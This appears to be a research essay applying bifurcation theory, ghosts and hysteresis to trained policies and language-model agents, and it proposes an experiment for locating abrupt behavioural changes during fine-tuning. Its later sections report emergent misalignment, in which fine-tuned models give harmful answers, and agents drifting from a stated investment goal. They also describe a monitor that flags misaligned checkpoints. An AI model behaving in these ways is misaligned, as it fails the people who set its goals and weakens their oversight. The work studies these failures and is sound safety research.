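An attractor can also move a long way without a bifurcation. Add a second weight b to the running example, so that the policy is a = c + bx − x³. Training takes c from −0.5 to 0.5, and b starts and ends at 1. If b stays at 1 throughout, the path crosses two folds, as before, and the state jumps at the second one. But training could lower b to −0.01, raise c, and then restore b. The closed loop then has a single hyperbolic attractor all along the path, and this attractor moves continuously from −1.19 to +1.19.

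The slide is very fast in the middle. At b = −0.01, changing c from −0.05 to 0.05 moves the attractor from −0.36 to 0.36, and at c = 0 the rate is 100 per unit of c. Someone who saw only the policies before and after such an update would probably call it a jump. Sieber and Thompson (2011), in *Nonlinear softening as a predictive precursor to climate tipping*, describe the same route in climate models, where the path passes close to a cusp, the point where two lines of folds meet. They conclude that a system can change rapidly when it narrowly misses a fold. The eigenvalue also gives a false alarm on this route, since it rises to −0.01 at c = 0 and then falls again without reaching zero.

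With two or more state variables, attractors can exchange places. For example, the system dx/dt = x − x³, dy/dt = −y has attractors at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Suppose a weight θ rotates the whole pattern of motion about the origin. The closed loops at every θ are equivalent, because a rotation maps each one onto any other. When θ reaches 180 degrees, the attractors have swapped places and the closed loop is identical to the original.

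A robot that starts at (0.5, 0) ends at (1, 0) both before and after the rotation. Halfway through, at 90 degrees, the basin boundary passes the start state and the goal jumps from (0, 1) to (0, −1). Someone who found the attractor at (1, 0) once and then followed it through training would wrongly report that the goal had moved to (−1, 0). To find the goal, they would also have to check which attractor the start states reach. The two attractors cannot swap places like this on a line, because they would have to pass through the repeller between them.

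### Weights that change during a run

The assumption that the weights stay fixed while the state settles is easy to break with a policy that keeps learning during an episode. Take the policy a = (x − w) − (x − w)³, which has attractors at w − 1 and w + 1 and a repeller at w. Changing w only shifts the pattern along the line, so no value of w is in the bifurcation set. If w rises at a steady speed v while the policy runs, the gap y = x − w follows

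dy/dt = −v + y − y³,

which is the running example with c = −v. Below a speed of 0.3849, a state that starts at the right-hand attractor keeps up with it. Above that speed it falls behind, and if w moves far enough, the repeller overtakes the state, which then settles at the left-hand attractor.

*Rethinking the Definition of Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021) describes this kind of switch, where the speed of a parameter change tips a system without the parameter passing a bifurcation point. In continuous time with one state variable, such tipping cannot happen if every earlier position of the attractor lies in the basin of every later one. *Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021) shows that this condition is not enough with two or more state variables, because a state can approach its attractor indirectly. *Rate-induced Tipping in Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2019) gives a map that meets the condition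 but still tips when the parameter changes fast enough.

Updating the weights only between episodes avoids the problem if each episode starts from a fresh state. If a recurrent policy instead keeps its hidden state through an update, its goal may depend on the size of the update as well as on the new weights.

### Ghosts

So far we have let every run settle completely. Real episodes end, and near a fold that matters a great deal. Just after an attractor and a saddle have merged and vanished, the state still moves very slowly through the place where they were. This slow region is a ghost. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, study it through the equation

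dx/dt = r + x².

For negative r there are two resting states, which merge at r = 0. For positive r there are none, and a trajectory that starts at x = 0 escapes after a time of

π / (2√r).

This escape time is 157 at r = 0.0001 and 15.7 at r = 0.01. In an episode of 100 time units, the state escapes well before the end at r = 0.01, while at r = 0.0001 it only reaches about 0.016 and seems to be at rest. The two policies appear to have different goals, but there is no bifurcation between them because r stays positive throughout.

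Conversely, a ghost can hide a bifurcation in a finite run. In the running example, a trajectory from −1 settles at −0.600 when c = 0.384. At c = 0.385 the left attractor no longer exists, but the trajectory takes about 240 time units to reach +1 and is still at −0.579 after 100 units. By c = 0.395 the trip takes about 23 units. Episodes of 100 units show a change of goal only when c reaches about 0.3855, although no bifurcation occurs there. The final state of a fixed-length episode is a continuous function of c throughout, although a very steep one.

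Dinc and colleagues show that training can make use of this. In their simplest model, r is the only weight, and the task is to output 0 until time T and 1 from then until 2T. The output switches when x escapes. With the output treated as a perfect switch, the loss is

|T − π/(2√r)| for r ≥ π²/(16T²), and T for smaller r.

For T = 100, the best value of r is 0.000247. Starting at ten times that value with a small learning rate, gradient descent made little progress for about 1,500 updates, and then the loss fell abruptly. Because r stayed positive throughout, this drop involved no bifurcation.

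The flat part of the loss also begins before the bifurcation. When r is below a quarter of its best value, the output never switches during the task, so the gradient is zero and learning stops. Dinc and colleagues calculate that a learning rate above 3π⁴/(32T⁵), or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ here, will eventually move r into this region.

They then trained recurrent networks of 100 units whose recurrent weight matrix had rank one, so a single variable describes the motion and scanning a line finds every resting state. With a low learning rate, the loss again fell abruptly, and there was exactly one resting state after every epoch. This is good evidence against a bifurcation, although checking only after each epoch could miss a pair of folds within an epoch. A higher learning rate pushed the network through a fold, after which its gradient stayed close to zero and the network never recovered.

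Networks of rank two, trained to remember which of two cues they had received, showed two abrupt drops in the loss in one run. The first came with a bifurcation that created two attractors, one for each answer, and the second came with two ghosts, which delayed the answer until it was due. These networks performed memory tasks without an environment, but the same slowdown can occur in a closed loop with a policy because the passage time depends only on the form of the equation near the ghost.

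Trajectories slow down near a fold, but also when they pass a saddle or when one variable is much slower than the rest, so slow motion alone does not prove that a fold is nearby. Koch and Nandan (2026), in *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems*, define a ghost as a place where the speed has a nonzero minimum, whose neighbourhood every trajectory eventually leaves, and where the minimum tends to a merged attractor and saddle, or a similar non-hyperbolic state, as the parameters approach a bifurcation. Their software, PyGhostID, searches trajectories for ghosts. They also show that some ghosts with two or more slow directions send trajectories out in several directions, so two runs that seem to rest in the same place may later end at different goals.

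### Bifurcations that leave the goal alone

Bifurcations that leave the goal unchanged are more common than abrupt changes of goal without a bifurcation. Some bifurcations affect only unstable states or attractors that no start state reaches. Others alter an attractor too little to matter, as when the single attractor of a = −x³ splits into two that are 0.02 apart. When the determinant of the sliding-mass controller changed sign, the topological type changed, but every trajectory still converged to the target.

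For bifurcations that do involve the attractor in use, Thompson, Stewart and Ueda gave a helpful classification in *Safe, explosive, and dangerous bifurcations in dissipative dynamical systems* (1994). They list the bifurcations that a system typically meets when a single parameter varies, and sort them by whether the attractor changes continuously. Thompson and Sieber (2011), in *Predicting climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation*, set out the classes in more detail:

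| Class | What happens to the attractor | Examples | If the parameter then goes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | It changes continuously | An oscillation that grows from zero size, bands of a chaotic attractor joining up | The state retraces its path |
| Explosive | It suddenly grows but still covers its old place | A resting state that opens into a large cycle, an interior crisis | The state retraces its path |
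| Dangerous | It vanishes or loses stability, and the state jumps elsewhere | A fold, an oscillation that is large from the start, a boundary crisis | The state stays at the new attractor |

A safe bifurcation leaves the goal nearly unchanged at first, but the goal may not stay that way for long. Thompson and Sieber warn that names such as "safe" are technical terms, since a column can collapse at a "safe" buckling point. The robot in the previous section began to circle its target at a radius of √μ, so it left a target region of radius 0.1 as soon as μ exceeded 0.01.

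An explosive bifurcation changes the goal from a place to a larger set that includes the place. Suppose a robot on a circular track has angular velocity w − cos A, where A is its angle. Just below w = 1, it comes to rest close to A = 0. Above w = 1, it goes round forever, so the attractor has grown from a point to the whole track. But the robot still slows down near A = 0 on every lap, an effect called a ghost of the old resting point. At w = 1.001, a lap takes about 140 time units and the robot spends 94% of them within half a radian of A = 0, so in a short episode it would still seem to be at rest.

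Only dangerous bifurcations fit the original claim, and even they may not affect the start states of interest. For instance, the fold at c = 0.3849 made almost no difference to the policy that started at 0.9.

The last column of the table describes a state that keeps running while the parameter changes. If c rises to 0.4 and returns to 0.3, such a state stays at the right-hand attractor, and c would have to fall below −0.3849 to bring it back to the left-hand one. However, a policy that restarts each episode from −1 goes back to the left-hand attractor as soon as c drops below 0.3849. The closed loop depends only on the current weights, so a goal can fail to return after a dangerous bifurcation only if the state carries over or if training cannot recover the old weights.

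The basin tells us how many start states such an event affects. Thompson and Sieber note that at a fold the attractor meets the edge of a basin that still has some size, whereas in the subcritical bifurcations, where an unstable state or cycle closes in on the attractor, the basin shrinks to nothing. The other robot from the previous section, whose distance from its target follows dr/dt = μr + r³ − r⁵, does both. With start states spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, the shares are:

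| μ | Share of starts that reach the target |
|---|---|
| Just below −0.25 | 100% |
| Just above −0.25 | 50% |
| −0.1 | 11% |
| −0.01 | 1% |

The share of start states that reach the target changes abruptly at μ = −0.25, in the fold that creates the large cycle. It then falls continuously to zero as μ approaches 0, so it does not jump when the target loses its stability there, even though that bifurcation is a dangerous one.

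### A corrected claim

Along a continuous path of weights, the goal reached from a given start state can change abruptly only at weights where the trajectory from that state fails to converge to a hyperbolic attractor. This can happen because an attractor appears, vanishes or loses stability, which is a bifurcation, or because the start state lies on a basin boundary, in which case there may be no bifurcation. For a spread of start states, the share that reaches each goal can jump only if convergence fails for a positive share of them at the same weights. This assumes that the weights stay fixed during each run, that the closed loop varies continuously with them, and that each run is long enough to settle.

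For someone who monitors training through a series of checkpoints, this supports the following inferences:

| Observation at two checkpoints | What follows |
|---|---|
| The attractors differ in number or kind | Every continuous path between the checkpoints meets the bifurcation set, provided the search missed nothing |
| The attractors match, but one start state has a new goal | A basin boundary may have passed it, the attractor may have drifted, or several bifurcations may have occurred in between |
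| The share of a broad spread of starts changes sharply | A fold is a good candidate, but only smaller steps can show a true jump |
| The goal changes in short episodes only | A ghost or a slow passage near a saddle is likely, and longer runs are needed |
| The goal is the same | Bifurcations may still have occurred, including some that affect other start states |

In a chaotic closed loop where whole intervals of weights lie in the bifurcation set, even the first inference says little about behaviour.

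One can tell which kind of switch has occurred by bisecting the segment between the checkpoints until the change of goal lies between two very close weights, then measuring how long both policies take to settle. Near a basin boundary, the settling time grows as the logarithm of the inverse distance to the switching weight. For the start at −0.2, the switching weight is c = 0.192 and the repeller's eigenvalue there is 0.88, so moving 100 times closer adds ln(100)/0.88, or about 5 time units. Near a fold, the settling time grows as one over the square root of the distance, so moving 100 times closer makes it ten times as long. As a second check, one can start Newton's method where the trajectory is slowest. At a basin boundary, it should find a hyperbolic saddle or repeller on both sides of the switch. At a fold, it finds two resting states close together on one side, with eigenvalues near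 the border of stability, and none on the other.

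## Language-model agents

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In a language-model agent, this model is the policy. Software around the model samples tokens one at a time, runs any tool call they contain, such as a web search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes this loop as continuing until the task is complete or the agent reaches a limit on turns, time or budget. The weights stay fixed during a run, and the agent and its tools form a closed loop.

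### What the state contains

Like a recurrent policy's state, a language-model agent's state includes memory as well as the environment that its tools act on. The memory consists of the context (the text the model can read at its next call) and any external memory, such as a notes file. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) defines the state as all observations received so far. That works as an input to the policy, but it omits changes to the environment that the agent hasn't observed yet.

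A model's output can depend heavily on the conversation that came before. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports playing the same 90 seconds of audio to a speech model twice, once after a fresh start and once after a long conversation. The entropy of its output, a measure of how unpredictable it is, was 0.28 after the fresh start and 7.76 after the long conversation.

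The rule for updating the context is also part of the closed loop. Some agents append every new message, some drop the oldest text once the context is full, and some replace old text with a summary. Two agents with the same weights but different rules for updating the context are therefore different dynamical systems.

A context that only grows never returns to an earlier state, so strictly speaking the loop has no resting states or cycles until the software starts deleting text. An agent that keeps repeating one search still adds failed attempts to its context, and these may eventually change what it does. We can therefore only describe attractors in terms of something smaller than the full state, such as the latest reply, but two runs with the same latest reply can continue differently.

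### Which assumptions fail

Text consists of discrete symbols, so deviations cannot be arbitrarily small and the eigenvalue test does not apply. If the agent always takes the most probable token and its tools are deterministic, the argument for grid worlds applies, and so does the proof that a change of type requires crossing the bifurcation set. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500,000 possible full contexts, and almost any update will change the most probable token in some of them. No run will ever reach most of those contexts, so we could infer very little about behaviour from the fact that training crossed a tie.

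Most agents sample their tokens, which makes the loop a Markov chain. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) proves that a model with a finite context that drops its oldest token when full has a unique stationary distribution that does not depend on the prompt. The proof requires every token to have positive probability, so it does not cover samplers that exclude unlikely tokens.

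A model's output can depend on its prompt for a very long time. Zekri and colleagues' toy model has two symbols and a context of three, which gives 14 states. Temperature sets how random the sampling is. The model reached its stationary distribution after about 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and about 300 steps at a temperature of 1, but at 0.2 it had not reached it after a million steps. No run of a real agent will be long enough to reach the stationary distribution, and what look like attractors are long-lived states like those that noise produced in the two-well example.

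### A criterion that can still be measured

For a fixed set of starting tasks, memory rule and run length, the ways a run can end can be grouped into labelled outcomes. The agent's behaviour at given weights is then the share of runs that ends in each outcome. Matching these shares is a weaker condition than topological equivalence, but anyone who can run the agent can estimate them.

These shares cannot jump along a continuous path of weights w(θ). The probability of any particular run is a product of token probabilities, which vary continuously with θ, and probabilities of tool results, which do not depend on θ once the calls are given. The share p of runs with a given outcome is a sum of such products. (A sampler that cuts off unlikely tokens can break this, because a token can suddenly cross the cutoff.)

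Sampling also limits how steep the change can be. Let N be the number of tokens in a run, and let i be an upper bound on the Fisher information per token, which measures how strongly the token probabilities respond to θ. Then

|dp/dθ| ≤ √(p(1 − p)·N·i).

For p to rise from 10% to 90%, θ must therefore change by at least 1.85/√(N·i). Making the runs 100 times as long reduces this minimum tenfold, so over long runs a gradual change in the model can produce a steep change in outcome.

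### Cycles and end states in text

The clearest attractor-like behaviour comes from a simple loop in which a model repeatedly paraphrases its own output. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this loop for 15 rounds, starting from a single sentence, and the text soon alternated between two versions. They scored this by how closely each paraphrase matched the one two rounds earlier, with 1 for a perfect match. On English sentences, the score was 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A single direct paraphrase has an edit distance of about 0.68, which gives a baseline score of about 0.32.

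The cycle persisted when the experimenters switched randomly between four prompts or alternated between four models. In a test on longer texts, replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cycle arises because paraphrasing can be undone, in that the original is always a good paraphrase of its own paraphrase. They also tried showing the model the previous version as well as the current one and requiring a text different from both. This change to the loop's memory lengthened the cycle to three steps, so the attractor changed while the weights stayed fixed.

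The loop's behaviour also depends on the instruction. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, with the same model, repeated paraphrasing made successive texts more alike, while repeated negation did not settle into a stable pattern.

Conversations between models can also become repetitive. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), 35 of 50 opening sentences led to loops within 25 turns, with each model reproducing the other's last message. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) compared where different models ended up after 20-turn debates on 20 topics. They also recount Anthropic's 2025 report that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 passed through philosophy and mutual gratitude and ended in exchanges of symbols.

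Ko and Geiping describe each model's final messages as a separate basin, partly because a separation score exceeded 1 for every model. But that score cannot be below 1. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the first model's own spread, W_A, which works out as

(W_A + W_B + D²) / W_A,

where W_B is the other model's spread and D is the distance between their centres. Two models with identical endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight reported scores are lower than that. The better evidence is that conversations with the same opening drifted apart by model, and that selected runs repeated with three random seeds ended in similar regions.

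*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) measured how hard such states are to leave. GPT-4o-mini continued its own text for 30 steps, and the experimenter inserted other text at one step. Even without an insertion, two runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. If there were only two possible endings, runs that split 77–23 between them would disagree that often, so a single pair of runs is nearly useless for comparing two sets of weights.

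The memory rule affected how long a disturbance lasted. When the loop kept only its last 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens pushed it out of its original cluster for the rest of the run in about 36% of runs. When it kept everything, this share rose to about 50%, and to 75–80% with 1,500 tokens. A dip in one measure of persistence at high doses shrank by 73% when Kaplanski extended the runs by 50 steps. Similarly, a ghost can look like an attractor in a short episode.

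### Agents that use tools

Agents that use tools are known to get stuck in loops. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a repeated tool call that returns the same observation, and finds that loops persist even when summaries are designed to preserve past actions. In the *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), where agents navigate a graph of linked pages, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped in 73% of medium-difficulty tasks. Kimi K2 recovered in 29% of cases and Llama in 17%. Recovery is possible because the agent's context records the detour, so the agent is in a different state when it returns to a page.

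Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested behavioural goals more directly in *Inherited Goal Drift*. They told agents to maximise profit in a simulated stock market while messages pressed them to favour low emissions, and measured drift as the share of money invested against the stated goal. Every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed close to zero drift over 30 steps from a fresh start. The other models then took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash generally drifted further over the next 10 steps, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

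For some models, the same weights and instruction led to different behaviour depending on the history. Two basins would produce this pattern, although 10 steps is too short to show that the drifted state lasts. In a related test where the goal changed partway through, several models invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks, so the portfolio, as well as the text, preserved part of the earlier behaviour.

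### Abrupt changes during fine-tuning

All these experiments kept each model's weights fixed. Studies of emergent misalignment change the weights by fine-tuning a model on bad examples from a narrow domain, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, which can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned this way gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time, over 168 prompts with eight answers each.

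*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner and colleagues, 2025) reported a sudden change. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), that paper produced the effect with a rank-one adapter, which adds the product of one column and one row to a weight matrix, and identified a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes.

Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce the transition in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using 6,000 financial questions, each with a safe and a risky answer. They trained on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, and saved the adapter every five steps. They measured behaviour by sampling 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. To detect a turn in the training path, they computed the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which run from the adapter's current weights to its weights five steps earlier and five steps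 later. The cosine is −1 on a straight path and +1 at a complete reversal.

Misalignment rose quickly in the first phase. The cosine spiked near step 200, but the spike did not line up with the change in behaviour, and in later phases the cosine peaked many times whether the model was getting better or worse.

The experiment's initial evidence of strong hysteresis, meaning that the model's behaviour depended on its training history, was confounded by answer length. About 40 safe examples realigned the model, and the second round of risky training then had little effect, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. With the lengths matched, risky training could misalign the model again, and the rapid realignment largely disappeared.

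*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports hysteresis in preference training, where a setting called β controls the strength of the training signal. Over five seeds, Mistral-7B averaged +0.29 on three logic questions after training at β = 0.01, but −0.12 after training first at 0.02 and then at 0.01. The second route took twice as many steps and ended at different weights, so this is path dependence in training and doesn't show that one closed loop has two attractors. The paper also reports a "phase transition", a band of β where the logic score turns slightly positive, but the scores in that band range from −0.06 to +0.16, and the standard deviation between seeds at a nearby β was about 0.13.

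Models with similar scores can have different weights. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that models whose behaviour has returned to baseline still give higher probability to their earlier training data. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) finds that checkpoints matched on behaviour can diverge under identical further training.

These fine-tuning studies tested behaviour using single responses or the probabilities of fixed answers. The studies of loops and conversations measured closed-loop behaviour, but did not track it as the weights changed along a path. None of these studies located a bifurcation in an agent's closed-loop behaviour.

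### Why single responses are not enough

A small model shows what a single-response test can miss. Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B, and tends to imitate its recent behaviour. If a share m of the actions in its context are B, the probability that the next one is B is

q(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(h + k(2m − 1)))).

Training changes h. The parameter k sets how strongly the agent imitates its context. If the context holds many actions, the long-run share of B settles at a value m where q(m) = m and the slope of q is below 1.

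With k = 1, there is one stable share of B for every h, and it changes smoothly with h. With k = 3, there are two stable shares for h between −0.415 and +0.415. An agent that starts with a context full of A keeps mostly choosing A until h reaches 0.415, where the share of B jumps from 21% to 96%. If h then falls while the agent keeps its context, the share doesn't drop back until h = −0.415.

A single-response test with an evenly mixed context (m = 1/2) gives 1/(1 + e^(−h)), which does not depend on k. Between the two folds, this value rises gradually from 40% to 60%, and the curve is the same for the agent that never jumps.

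### An experiment to find the bifurcation

The experiment needs to vary the weights finely while measuring whole runs:

1. Fine-tune an agent and save the weights often. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked 468 checkpoints through seven directions in the models' internal activations. Their monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints, so a similar one could suggest where to look, although harmless training can also cause large internal shifts.
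2. Take checkpoints w₀ and w₁ on either side of the change and interpolate along the straight segment w(θ) between them, as before. With a low-rank adapter, this means interpolating the matrix that the adapter adds, because interpolating its two factors separately gives a curved path.
3. Fix the tasks, tools, memory rule, temperature and outcome labels before looking at any results. At each θ, measure single responses as well as long runs.
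4. Start half of the runs from histories produced at w₀ and half from histories produced at w₁. With 21 values of θ and 200 runs from each kind of history, this takes 8,400 runs, and the standard error of each share is at most about 3.5 percentage points.
5. Repeat with runs several times as long. Also carry some runs through rising and then falling values of θ without clearing their context, waiting at each value for the behaviour to settle.

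The fourth step tests for hysteresis. If the two kinds of history lead to different outcomes at the same θ, and the difference lasts much longer than the agent takes to settle, the loop has two long-lived states at that θ. The counterpart of a fold would be a value of θ where one of these states stops being long-lived, so that runs started in it leave about as quickly as the agent settles.

The outcome may change steeply at the same θ for both histories. If single responses change just as steeply there, the model itself has changed abruptly and the loop is not amplifying the change. If single responses change gradually, the loop is amplifying the change, but there is no evidence of a fold without a lasting gap between the histories.

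This comparison needs some controls. The two sets of histories should match in length and style, because answer length affected Rao and colleagues' first result. Where the task allows it, some runs should combine an old transcript with a fresh environment, to separate the effect of the text from the effect of environment state such as Menon and colleagues' portfolios. Some histories should also come from the same θ that continues them, because performance can change when one model takes over another's conversation, as *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) measures.
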